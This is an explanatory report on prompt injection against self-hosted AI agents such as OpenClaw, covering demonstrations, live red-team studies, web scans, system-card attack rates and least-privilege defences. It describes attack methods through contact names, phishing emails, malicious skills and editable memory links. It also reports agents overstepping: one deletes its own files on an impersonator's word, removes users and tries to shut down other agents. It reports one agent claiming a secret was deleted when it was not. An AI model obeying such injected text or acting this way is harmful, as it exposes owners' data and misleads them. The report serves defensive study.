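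If the owner reviews memories only after they are saved, a false one can do harm before it is found. Approving each one first avoids that delay but interrupts the owner. Neither works well if the owner stops reading the entries, and the email study assumes that users don't routinely check what their agent has stored. Wang and colleagues note that someone could check an invented refund history against outside records, but there is no such record for a backup address in the owner's profile. Only the owner knows whether that address is right, so an owner with little time would do best to start with addresses, account details and standing permissions.

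## Have such attacks happened outside benchmarks?

Yes, but there is much more evidence that these attacks work than that they have harmed anyone. In demonstrations, such as EchoLeak and the link-preview leak in OpenClaw, researchers attack a system they set up themselves, which shows only that the attack is possible. In live studies, people who have agreed to take part interact with working agents over days or weeks, so the failures are less staged. Scans of websites and email find injected text that strangers published or sent, but don't show whether an agent obeyed it. The strongest evidence comes from confirmed cases in which a real user lost data or money because of an injection, and there are few of those.

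### Contacts, location pins and ordinary email

In *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects*, the security company Imperva demonstrated an attack on OpenClaw through three inputs from WhatsApp: a shared contact, a vCard (a standard file for contact details) and the label on a shared location. The attacker puts an instruction in the name or label. WhatsApp shows only the start of a long contact name, so the owner sees nothing odd and might pass the contact to the agent, perhaps to have it look the person up. OpenClaw put the name straight into the prompt, without the boundary markers it places around web pages.

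Imperva tested an agent running on a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro. It got the agent to download a script from Imperva's server and run it through each of the three inputs. The script only created an empty file, but a real attacker could have supplied a harmful one. The same kind of instruction failed when it was hidden in an image. Imperva thinks this is because developers have trained models against that well-known trick but not against unusual inputs. That fits the suggestion by Ye and colleagues that models memorise what attacks look like, although a handful of tests on one model can't confirm it.

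OpenClaw changed this in version 2026.4.23, which moves contact names, vCard fields and location labels out of the main prompt and into a separate channel for untrusted metadata. The model presumably still reads them, so the change makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Imperva found similar handling in other assistants. It also warned that one widely shared contact could compromise many agents, but did not test this.

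The security company Varonis published another demonstration, *Phishing for Lobsters*, in June 2026. It needed no hidden text. The researchers sent four phishing emails to an OpenClaw agent whose Gmail inbox was full of invented business email and mock passwords. They ran each test with two sets of instructions, one of which told the agent to verify a sender's identity before acting. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

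The sender of one email used an outside Gmail address and posed as a team leader who needed access to a test system during an outage. The agent searched the mailbox and sent back cloud access keys, database passwords and server logins. Another email was a casual request for that week's customer export, and the agent sent a file covering 247 invented companies. Both attacks worked even when the agent had instructions to verify senders.

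The agent did better when the warning signs were technical. With the stricter instructions, it refused to interact with a fake gift-card page. Without those instructions, it entered made-up login details and recognised the page as phishing only after the page rejected the details. In the last test, a malicious app asked for access to the agent's Google account. The agent checked where the login request would lead and stopped before granting access.

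Varonis calls this "agent phishing" and distinguishes it from prompt injection because the request is made openly and looks like normal business, though the company concedes that some of its tests fall in between. The two successful emails still count as prompt injection in the broader sense of the term. The distinction matters for defences because a filter that looks for hidden or suspicious commands would probably not flag a polite request for a spreadsheet.

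There was also no bug for OpenClaw to fix. The Hacker News (2026) contrasts this with Imperva's attack, which was patched, and notes that the remedy here is to limit what the agent can do on its own. Varonis says that stricter instructions "measurably reduced compromise rates", but it doesn't publish the rates or the number of runs, so its tests don't show how often such emails would work. Irarrázaval's agent, which ran on a different model, leaked nothing after receiving thousands of hostile emails, some with a similar emergency story.

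### Six agents and twenty researchers

The best live study so far is *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, early 2026), which gave twenty AI researchers two weeks to use six OpenClaw agents and try to break them. Each agent had its own virtual machine, with memory, an email account, a shell and a connection to Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had no restrictions on their tools and could rewrite their own operating instructions.

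Many of the failures began with a plain request from someone who wasn't the agent's owner. One participant told an agent named Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the participant, and then the full text of nine emails. Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number, but when the person asked for the emails instead, it provided them without removing the number or bank details. The researchers had planted that information, so no real person's number leaked.

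Another participant changed their Discord display name to match Ash's owner's. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash detected that the account ID was not the owner's. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the name as proof of identity, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access. OpenClaw's allowlists have had the same weakness, and The Hacker News reports five more chat add-ons that matched entries by display name. OpenClaw has patched all five, but patching an allowlist doesn't help when the model itself determines who the owner is.

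The attack closest to indirect injection also used Ash's memory. A participant persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. It was stored as a Gist that the participant could edit, and Ash saved the link in its memory file. The participant later added new rules and reminded Ash to check them. Ash then removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked. An owner who reviewed changes to the memory file wouldn't have seen the new rules, because the saved link stayed the same.

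Some of the damage came from the remedies the agents chose. Ash was asked to delete an email containing a secret but had no tool for deleting email, so it got the participant's approval and reset its whole local mail setup. It reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the mail provider's server. In another test, a participant set two agents to reply to each other, and they did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens.

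The agents resisted attacks that were easier to recognise. They refused encoded instructions, instructions inside an image, and text made to look like an administrator's override. They also refused to forge an email's sender address. Varonis found much the same pattern, in which agents recognised suspicious techniques but handed over data when someone simply asked for it.

The study gives no failure rates. Shapira and colleagues wanted to find vulnerabilities, not estimate how common they were, and they did not record every failed attempt. Several participants tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. OpenClaw's maintainers could object that the setup ignored their advice. They design each gateway for people who trust one another, but in this study twenty people had permission to attack. That objection is fair for the Discord results but weaker for email, because an owner who connects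 a mailbox can't choose who writes to it.

### MITRE's four cases

MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw, published on 9 February 2026, covers four cases from the preceding weeks. The cases have different causes, and only one is a clear example of indirect prompt injection.

| Date | What happened | Kind of evidence | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January | A researcher found hundreds of control panels open to the internet, read stored credentials and gained full control inside a container | Exposure of real installations | Missing access control |
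| 26 January | Researchers published a skill that could run code on the machine of anyone who used it | Demonstration | A malicious skill with a hidden prompt |
| 1 February | A researcher showed that clicking one link could let an attacker change OpenClaw's settings and run commands outside the sandbox | Demonstration | A conventional software flaw |
| 3 February | Researchers at HiddenLayer used a web page to make the agent run a script that planted instructions in later system prompts | Demonstration | Indirect prompt injection |

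The researcher in the first case sent prompts to the agent only after getting into a control panel meant for its operator. An attacker with that access doesn't need to trick the model into treating a stranger's text as the owner's. The third attack went through the browser and the gateway, so even a model that resisted every injection would not have stopped it. Closing the panels and patching the gateway would stop those two attacks, but not the one from the hostile web page.

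In the second case, MITRE credits the skill with more than 4,000 downloads in an hour. MITRE also says the researchers exploited flaws in the registry's programming interface to make the skill look trustworthy. The download figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people ran the skill, and it does not establish a mass compromise.

MITRE also grades how mature each attack technique is. It marks prompt injection as "demonstrated". It marks compromised skills and data theft through an agent's tools as "realized", meaning real attackers have used them. These grades apply to a technique wherever it has appeared, so they don't show that anyone stole data from an OpenClaw user.

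### ClawHavoc and other malicious skills

Criminals have used malicious skills against the public. In February 2026, Koi Security reported a campaign it named ClawHavoc, which had put hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub. Many were disguised as useful tools, with instructions to first install another program, which was password-stealing malware. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another group in June, two of which carried password-stealing malware for Macs.

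These attacks were found in the wild, but most of the harm comes from ordinary malware that a person or an agent was persuaded to install. Counting them as prompt injections would make injection look more common than the evidence supports. The number of malicious skills is also a poor guide to the number of victims, since some skills may have had no users.

### Injected text on the public web

Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, also looked for injected text on websites. They searched 1.2 billion addresses in a web archive from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 typical phrases, then checked the matches partly by hand. They added smaller samples from two services that scan the internet for connected machines. They confirmed 15,387 of 31,206 possible injections. Those in the web archive appeared on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million addresses.

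Only 13 of the cases were meant to extract data, and nine of those targeted only the system's own instructions. The largest group, with 8,894 cases, was meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense. There were 4,093 cases meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 meant to reveal whether a visitor was a bot. Commands, such as ones to delete files or databases, appeared in 157 cases. Some cases fit more than one group.

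Most of the text came from the website's operator, and user comments accounted for only 1.4% of cases. An agent that reads a forum may therefore be less likely to encounter an injection from another visitor than from the operator, who perhaps just wants to keep bots away.

Khodayari and Acharya also tested whether the injections worked, in 5,200 trials with 13 models. Smaller models followed up to 8% of the injections when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The models were summarising pages, so the results don't show how often an agent would misuse a tool. They do suggest that injections could be slightly more effective when a fetching tool strips a page to plain text.

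Google published a similar scan in April 2026, using monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. It mostly found pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, and text meant to deter AI agents. The few attempts at data theft were simple, and Google saw little use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published. Pages it classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the number of pages, so the increase could be only a few pages if the starting number was very small.

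Eight pages in a million is a low rate, so Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* exaggerated when it described the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. Both scans could have missed many attacks, though, because they searched for known phrases and would miss an attack with unusual wording. They also had no access to private email, group chats or shared folders.

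### Attacks by email and the known victims

Companies that sell email security can see some of that private traffic. Scholten and Filar (2026), who work for one such company, Sublime, say in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections they had been seeing tried to trick AI security tools into judging a harmful email safe. These injections target the filter that inspects the message, and the eventual victim may be a person who clicks on a phishing link. They are not necessarily written to make an agent that reads the mailbox do anything.

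Security companies' detection counts measure how many messages or pages a product flagged among its customers, so they can rise when the product improves or the company gains customers. They don't show whether an agent read the text, obeyed it or had access to anything valuable. The companies also profit from concern about the threat, although that doesn't make their samples false.

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that people on closed criminal forums are developing and selling tools for indirect prompt injection, including injection through calendar invitations and malicious advertising. In July, Tarre (2026) reported in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* that sellers were offering subscriptions. These offers are evidence that sellers hope to make money from the technique, but criminals exaggerate what they sell, and neither report establishes that a buyer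 used a tool successfully.

Confirmed losses are the least documented part of the record. The security company Darktrace wrote in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026) that prompt injection had only a handful of confirmed victims so far. That count is seven months old and predates Proofpoint's findings, so it can't establish how many there are in December. It was probably too low even in May, because an owner whose agent leaked a file through a web request may never notice, and one who does may have no reason to tell anyone.

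### Warnings from public authorities

Some authorities, including China's in March, have acted without a count of victims. According to The Hacker News, the Dutch data protection authority told people and organisations not to run OpenClaw on systems that hold sensitive data, because of the risk of data breaches and account takeovers. Those risks also come from exposed control panels and malicious skills, so the warning isn't evidence about prompt injection in particular. The advice is still sensible, but people who installed the agent to handle their email will find it hard to follow, since most mailboxes contain sensitive data.

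## How well do the models themselves resist?

An owner who connects a mailbox can't keep hostile text out of it, so a lot depends on how the model responds to that text. Published attack success rates range from zero to more than 90%. Much of that variation comes from the tests, which differ in where attackers can write, how many tries they get, and whether they can revise the attack after seeing the defence.

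### Defences in and around the model

To teach a model to rank instructions by source, developers train it on examples where instructions conflict. In one example, a user might ask for a summary of an email that asks for something else. The developer rewards the model for summarising the email and penalises it for doing what the email asked. After many such examples, text inside tool markers is less likely to lead to a tool call that the user didn't want. The training changes only the model's probabilities, not how the runtime works, and its effect on an unfamiliar attack depends on how well it generalises.

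People can write only so many examples, so developers also train models against automated attackers. One model writes injections, software checks which ones worked, and the developer trains the defending model on them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's abilities and safety, describes this approach, with an attacker called GPT-Red. OpenAI trains the model both to resist malicious instructions and to finish legitimate tasks, because a model trained only to resist could do so by abandoning any task that looked suspicious.

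Marking untrusted text is cheaper and requires no model training. Software labels the outside text, and the system prompt explains the label. OpenClaw, for example, puts boundary markers at the start and end of a passage. Microsoft researchers named a stronger variant spotlighting. It changes the whole passage so that no part looks like ordinary input, for example by putting a special character between all the words. These labels give the model information it would otherwise lack, but they only help if the model acts on that information.

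A classifier, usually a smaller model, reads incoming text before the main model does and estimates how likely it is to contain an injection. Software blocks any text that scores above a threshold. The threshold is hard to set because hostile messages are rare. Suppose one email in 1,000 is hostile, and a classifier catches 90% of hostile emails but also flags 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 emails, it would correctly flag nine and wrongly flag about 100. With about eleven false alarms for every real one, an owner would probably loosen the threshold or stop checking the alerts.

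Classifiers also tend to miss polite requests like the ones that fooled Varonis's agent. According to Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, when a detection tool such as PromptGuard does catch an attack, it throws out the email, along with whatever the user needed from it.

Model providers can run classifiers and other safeguards on their own servers. An owner who runs an open-weight model at home has only the model's own resistance and any protections the agent software adds.

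### What the developers report

System cards measure attack success in at least two ways. One is the average success rate of single attempts. The other is the chance that at least one of several attempts works, which is always at least as high and often much higher. If a model resists 14 attempts and fails on the fifteenth, the attack success rate is about 7% by the first measure and 100% by the second.

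The table gives figures for three models. Each test used different attacks, so the figures show how much the conditions matter but can't be used to rank the models. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's card, and the Fable 5 figure comes from a summary by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026).

| Model and date | Surface | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
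| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Third-party content, OpenAI's own test | Average per attack | Not stated | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Coding, tool use and computer use, Gray Swan's test | 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Coding | 200 per scenario | Not stated | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding in a constrained environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
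| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, extended thinking | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, extended thinking | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, extended thinking | 200 | On | 57.1% |

The two GPT-6 Astra figures differ by a factor of 40, and the number of attempts explains only part of that. OpenAI's own test uses automated attacks from GPT-Red, which OpenAI also trained the model against, so the test probably resembles the training. On that test, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18.

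The other test came from Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attack tools. It used 1,810 attacks selected from competitions in early 2026, which aimed to steal or destroy data, compromise systems or make unauthorised payments. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, failed within 15 attempts in an estimated 27.0% of cases, compared with 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. This is a large improvement against attacks from outside the models' developer, but the attacks predate GPT-6 Astra's release, so nobody wrote them in response to it.

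In another OpenAI test, an agent with a browsing task but no internet connection could find a simulated message board, similar to the shared spaces that self-hosted agents read. The board was full of instructions to behave badly, for instance by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% isn't an estimate of how often it would happen in normal use.

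Agents can also leak data without any injection, apparently even when the model has learned to resist it. In another of OpenAI's tests, agents worked in realistic office applications with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-6 Astra exposed data in 4.3% of cases, compared with 14.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to 8.8%, but GPT-6 Astra's stayed about the same, at 4.5%.

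Indirect attacks remain harder to resist than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often against GPT-5.6 than attacks typed into the chat. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, another model in the GPT-6 family, resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones. It therefore failed to resist nearly three in every hundred indirect attacks, the kind an email agent faces. A good result for the top model in a family may not carry over to the others, so an owner needs the results for the exact model the agent uses.

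Anthropic's models have also improved. Digital Applied reports a drop from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.41% for Claude Fable 5, about a fivefold reduction. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark. Opus 4.8's 2.09% in coding is higher than Opus 4.6's 0%, probably because the test became harder rather than because the newer model is easier to attack. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models get nearly perfect scores on them, and Anthropic introduced a new benchmark with Claude Sonnet 5.

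Both companies published cards for newer models in November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the 17th and Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.2 a little earlier. The figures in the table are therefore at least one model generation behind. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on prompt injection in agentic systems in Anthropic's card.

Resistance also depends on how the surrounding program presents text to the model, and no system card can cover every program. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted nearly all of LivePI's attacks through email, files and web pages, but none through group chat. Training a model to distrust tool results gives little protection if the agent passes strangers' messages to it as user requests.

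### From one attempt to many

Against Opus 4.6 on the graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and Anthropic measured a 78.6% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. Repeated attempts helped the attacker a lot, but far less than they would have if every attempt had the same chance of success p and no attempt affected another. The chance of at least one success in n attempts would then be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 86% after ten attempts and practically 100% after 200.

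The likely reason is that scenarios differ. An attacker might succeed quickly in one and fail 200 times in a row in another, because the wording, the task and the model's behavior stay much the same between attempts. The two 200-attempt figures also match 11 and 8 successes out of 14. If the test did have about 14 scenarios, the safeguards prevented attacks from succeeding in three of them, and the percentages are much less precise than they look.

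The same effect appears at a much lower level in reported figures for Claude Opus 5, whose Anthropic system card is dated 24 July 2026. Attack success was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% over 15, whereas 15 independent attempts would give 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, because even a true single-attempt rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%. The figures are useful here only for the arithmetic, because a rate given without the attack surface and safeguards tested is a poor guide to what would happen in an inbox.

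A made-up example reproduces both numbers. Suppose attacks never succeed in 967 of 1,000 scenarios, and each attempt has a 6% chance of success in the other 33. A single attempt at every scenario would then succeed in about two of the 1,000, or 0.2%. Over 15 attempts, each of the 33 weak scenarios has a 60% chance of at least one success, so attacks would succeed in about 20 scenarios, or 2.0%.

The difference grows with the number of attempts. With 200 independent attempts at 0.2% each, the attacker would succeed in 33% of scenarios. In the example, nearly all 33 weak scenarios would have failed by then and the other 967 would still hold, so the success rate would level off at 3.3%. This is better for most owners, but if an owner's setup matches one of the weak scenarios, a persistent attacker would have a 95% chance of success within about 50 attempts.

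Email makes it easy to repeat an attack. In Irarrázaval's 2026 public challenge, one participant sent 20 variations in four minutes. At that rate, 200 attempts would take 40 minutes.

### Six thousand emails and no leak

In that challenge, more than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails to an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, and none of them got a file of secrets out of it. This is the most encouraging evidence from a real OpenClaw installation. Participants posed as administrators and auditors, invented emergencies and wrote in several languages. The agent's short rules prohibited it from revealing credentials, changing its own files, running code or sending data out, even if an email contained instructions to do so. Irarrázaval could see in the model's reasoning that it referred back to these rules.

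If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 6,000 emails, that upper limit is 0.05% per email. At that rate, an owner who attracted enough attention to receive 1,000 hostile emails would have a 39% chance of at least one leak.

But the emails weren't independent. Many came from the same people, who reused their own ideas, and all of them tested one model with one set of rules. Counting each of the 2,000 participants as a single trial would raise the bound to 0.15%. Some emails weren't serious attacks, such as those congratulating the agent on its popularity. The agent had also become more cautious after reading obvious attacks in batches and noting that the flood of messages looked like an exercise. OpenAI treats a model's awareness of being tested as a limitation of its own alignment evaluations, and the same limitation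 probably applies here.

The bound also describes the average email from this group of senders. An attacker with more skill, time or money could succeed more often, and weak attempts by other people would not reveal that, however many there were.

The challenge was also a poor test of attacks that build over several emails, because Irarrázaval had told the agent not to reply. Replying to thousands of people would have cost too much. The agent could still send email, and persuading it to answer was part of the game. Participants therefore had to overcome two instructions at once, with almost no feedback. They couldn't ask a harmless question, see how the agent answered and build on that. An attacker might be able to do so with an agent that handles its owner's correspondence, since that agent has to reply to some people. Irarrázaval thinks 20 emails back and forth would be more dangerous than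 20 separate attempts, and would let the agent reply to everyone if he could afford it.

The target was also unusually easy to recognise. A request for the contents of a secrets file is suspicious in almost any context, and the rules named that file. Agents on other models have failed against less obvious attacks that participants weren't attempting here, such as getting a false address into the agent's memory or an ordinary spreadsheet out of the mailbox.

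The result left Irarrázaval less worried about prompt injection and much more optimistic, but still unwilling to trust an agent with arbitrary permissions. Irarrázaval also suspects a smaller model would have done worse. These conclusions seem fair.

### When the attacker can adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and 12 colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, October 2025) shows how misleading a test can be when the attacker gets no feedback. It examines 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including warnings and markings around untrusted text, special training, and classifiers. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them.

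Those low rates mostly came from fixed lists of attacks, which test a defence against attacks written before it existed. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues instead designed attacks for each defence. In one method, a program proposes many versions of an injection, tries them against the defended model and uses the ones that come closest to working to write the next batch. They also ran a contest with more than 500 people. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time against these adaptive attacks. They argue that a defender has to commit to a design first, and an attacker can then study it.

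These results may overstate how easily current agents can be attacked. The attackers could try repeatedly and see what happened, while a stranger who emails someone else's agent may get no feedback. The defences were also mostly research prototypes, and developers have since trained newer models against automated attackers. But an attack can succeed without feedback from the target. In the July 2026 study of false memories, the researchers rehearsed on a simulated agent, and a single email then worked in most tests against OpenClaw. Because OpenClaw is free to download, an attacker can also rehearse on a private copy with the same model.

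*ClawSafety*, a benchmark published in April 2026, is closer to daily work with a self-hosted agent. It has 120 scenarios in fields such as software engineering, finance, medicine and law, and hides hostile text in a skill file, an email from a trusted sender or a web page. The attacks succeeded in 40% to 75% of cases, depending on which of five models ran the agent. Text in skill files succeeded most often, which fits the greater trust agents place in them.

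Differences between the two tests can explain the gap between these rates and Irarrázaval's zero. *ClawSafety*'s emails came from people the agent had reason to trust and were relevant to its work, whereas Irarrázaval's agent received emails from strangers and had no work to do for them. The strongest model in *ClawSafety* also resisted attempts to make it forward credentials or destroy data, though it failed against other attacks. A secrets file is the sort of target that the best models already protect. The benchmark used a fixed set of scenarios, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

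Newer models are still vulnerable. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which it believes no other benchmark has broken. But PromptArmor's business depends on the risk of prompt injection, and a company looking for successes will select attacks that work. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that current models can fail than of how often they do.

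### Training on the same trick

Automated attackers can produce thousands of working injections, but a larger collection may not give developers better protection. In a November 2026 study from three universities (Waterloo in Canada, Zhejiang in China and KTH in Sweden), the larger collection gave worse protection in three of four comparisons.

According to Zorz, the researchers ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. In their worst tests, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's failed in 11 of 40.

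The researchers partly blame repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse it, so the training data contains thousands of versions of a few ideas. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it by wording, and RL-Hammer's developers had found that changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text was enough to satisfy the check.

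A difference of eight tasks out of 40 could be chance, so the pattern across the comparisons is stronger evidence than this one result. The researchers had also picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already broke them on the unprotected model, so the result of 19 out of 40 applies to known weak spots. The explanation does fit the earlier role-confusion study, which suggested that models may be memorising what attacks look like. It is also a reason for caution when a vendor advertises how many attacks it trained on.

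The researchers' remedy, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacking tool an extra reward for finding a new technique. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models tested. Adaptive attackers with around 250 tries still succeeded on up to four of the 40 weak tasks (10%). The training didn't make the agent overcautious, as Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks when there was no attack, up from 61.86% before.

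PIPETTE's two results come from the same kind of model and differ mainly in the attacker and the choice of tasks. A developer could truthfully publish either as the model's attack success rate.

### How low is low enough?

Optimists can argue that training helps models resist injection and keeps improving. On the same Gray Swan attacks, the failure rate fell by more than two-thirds from one generation of OpenAI's models to the next. People accept spam filters and bank fraud checks that sometimes fail because the remaining losses are tolerable. An owner who receives five serious injection emails a year, each with a 0.2% chance of working, has about a 1% chance of a successful attack that year. Many people would accept that risk for an agent that mostly sorts newsletters and moves appointments.

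Willison has argued the other side, writing in his post on the lethal trifecta that stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. Attackers look for the cases that fail and return to them, whereas accidents happen at random. At the same 0.2% success rate, someone who emailed 100,000 owners would compromise about 200 of them. A single success is enough to copy an owner's mailbox, and the owner can't undo the copying.

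Much of the disagreement arises because each side is considering different people's risk. A single owner with few enemies and little to steal may reasonably rely on a strong model for low-stakes work, but a targeted journalist or a project with hundreds of thousands of installations can't. Owners also share the same few models, so their failures are correlated, as repeated attempts are. An attacker who finds wording that works on one OpenClaw agent can send it to every other agent with the same model and a similar setup, at a success rate far above the published average, until the developer retrains the model or updates a classifier.

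## What does least privilege mean for an agent's channels and files?

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its task needs. Even the best models sometimes follow instructions in hostile text, but the owner can limit in advance what an agent could access if that happens. The rule comes from a list of design principles that Jerome Saltzer began in 1974. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), he drew them from Multics, an early computer system with many simultaneous users, and expanded the list a year later with Michael Schroeder.

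Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), wrote that every program and user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. They also listed the principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a system should refuse access unless someone has granted it. OpenClaw's switch from a denylist to an allowlist for the settings an agent may change follows this second principle.

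For a self-hosted agent, least privilege means limiting who may message it, what it may read, what it may do and where it may send data. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (19 February 2026) is strict on nearly all of these. It tells organisations to treat OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and to keep it off ordinary work and personal computers. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* is more relaxed and lists a personal agent with full access and no sandbox as a common pattern. Microsoft sells many of the products it recommends, but its most useful advice requires only a spare machine and a second set of accounts.

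### Who may address the agent

By default, OpenClaw sends unknown senders a pairing code that expires after an hour, and each channel holds at most three pending pairing requests. The stricter allowlist setting blocks unknown senders without offering a code. Both settings stop strangers from making requests of the agent, though adding each new contact takes a moment's work.

Approving a sender does not vet the text that sender passes on. If the owner's sister forwards a chain letter or pastes in part of a web page, the agent receives it as her request. Giving each sender a separate session keeps one person's conversation out of another's context, but all senders still share the agent's tools.

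OpenClaw advises owners to decide who can trigger the agent in a group chat based on who belongs to the group. It describes letting anyone in a private family group trigger the agent as normal, and recommends sender allowlists or a mention requirement where strangers can join or post. Membership can change after the owner chooses a setting, so an allowlist is safer in any group where others can add people. Neither an allowlist nor a mention requirement helps when an approved member copies hostile text into their own message.

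### What it may read

OpenClaw has an optional setting that confines its file tools to the workspace folder. The setting doesn't cover the shell, so a shell command could still open any file the user account can open. To limit the agent to one folder, the owner also has to remove the shell or run it in a sandbox.

By default, an agent's tools inside a sandbox use a separate workspace instead of the agent's real one. The owner can give them read-only or read-write access to the real workspace. Read-only access protects files from deletion and keeps injected notes out of memory, but the agent can still send whatever it reads through any open output.

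Owners can also share other folders with the agent. OpenClaw refuses some of these, including the usual locations of login keys and cloud credentials. This is a denylist, so it wouldn't block a spreadsheet of passwords in the documents folder. Following the fail-safe principle, the owner would share one folder and copy into it only the files the agent needs.

The same approach works for online accounts. Microsoft recommends creating accounts, access tokens and data solely for the agent. An agent with its own mailbox can read the bookings its owner forwards, but not the rest of the owner's email. A forwarded booking can still contain an injection, but an attacker has less data to steal. Microsoft also recommends limiting the agent to non-sensitive data, which is hard for a personal assistant because even a calendar can show when the owner's house will be empty.

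Microsoft prefers short-lived tokens, which are login credentials that expire. A stolen token that expires in an hour is less useful to an attacker than a permanent password. But an injection can still make the agent misuse a token before it expires, and many programs renew their tokens automatically, so the misuse can continue after that.

A safer design keeps the credential away from the agent. Docker (2026) describes a sandbox in which a proxy, a program that relays network requests, adds the model provider's key to each outgoing request. Injected text can't make the agent leak a key it never had, but it can still make the agent send requests that use the key. A proxy that always replaced the key in a request with the owner's would probably also have stopped the Claude Cowork attack, since the stolen file would have gone to the victim's own account.

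According to Microsoft, a backup of only the workspace saves the agent's working state without credentials, while a backup of the whole OpenClaw directory also saves its tokens. Microsoft advises owners to reinstall regularly and to rebuild at once if the agent behaves oddly. To rebuild, they need a backup from before the trouble started, because a later one could restore an injected memory.

### What it may do

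Removing a tool makes it unavailable to the agent whatever the model outputs, whereas a rule in the agent's instructions only makes an action less likely. OpenClaw applies tool restrictions in layers. According to OpenClaw, each layer can only narrow what earlier layers allow, and a denial always takes precedence, so a permissive setting for one agent can't override a strict general rule.

For agents that handle untrusted content, OpenClaw's documentation recommends denying the tools that change the gateway's settings, schedule jobs, start other agents and message other sessions. It includes scheduled jobs because they keep running after the conversation that created them ends. An owner who copies the sample configuration for a public agent on the same page will get a more permissive agent than this. The sample allows the tools for starting agents and messaging sessions, although it limits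 the agent to its own session and those it has started.

Since the fixes in April, OpenClaw has also changed how agents alter their own settings. The settings tool can now only read the configuration and start updates that the owner requests. For other changes, the agent uses a separate tool, which asks a person to approve them if the agent has restricted access. Under full access, the default, the tool makes permitted changes without asking, so an owner who accepts the default lets the agent change its own settings as well as access files and run shell commands.

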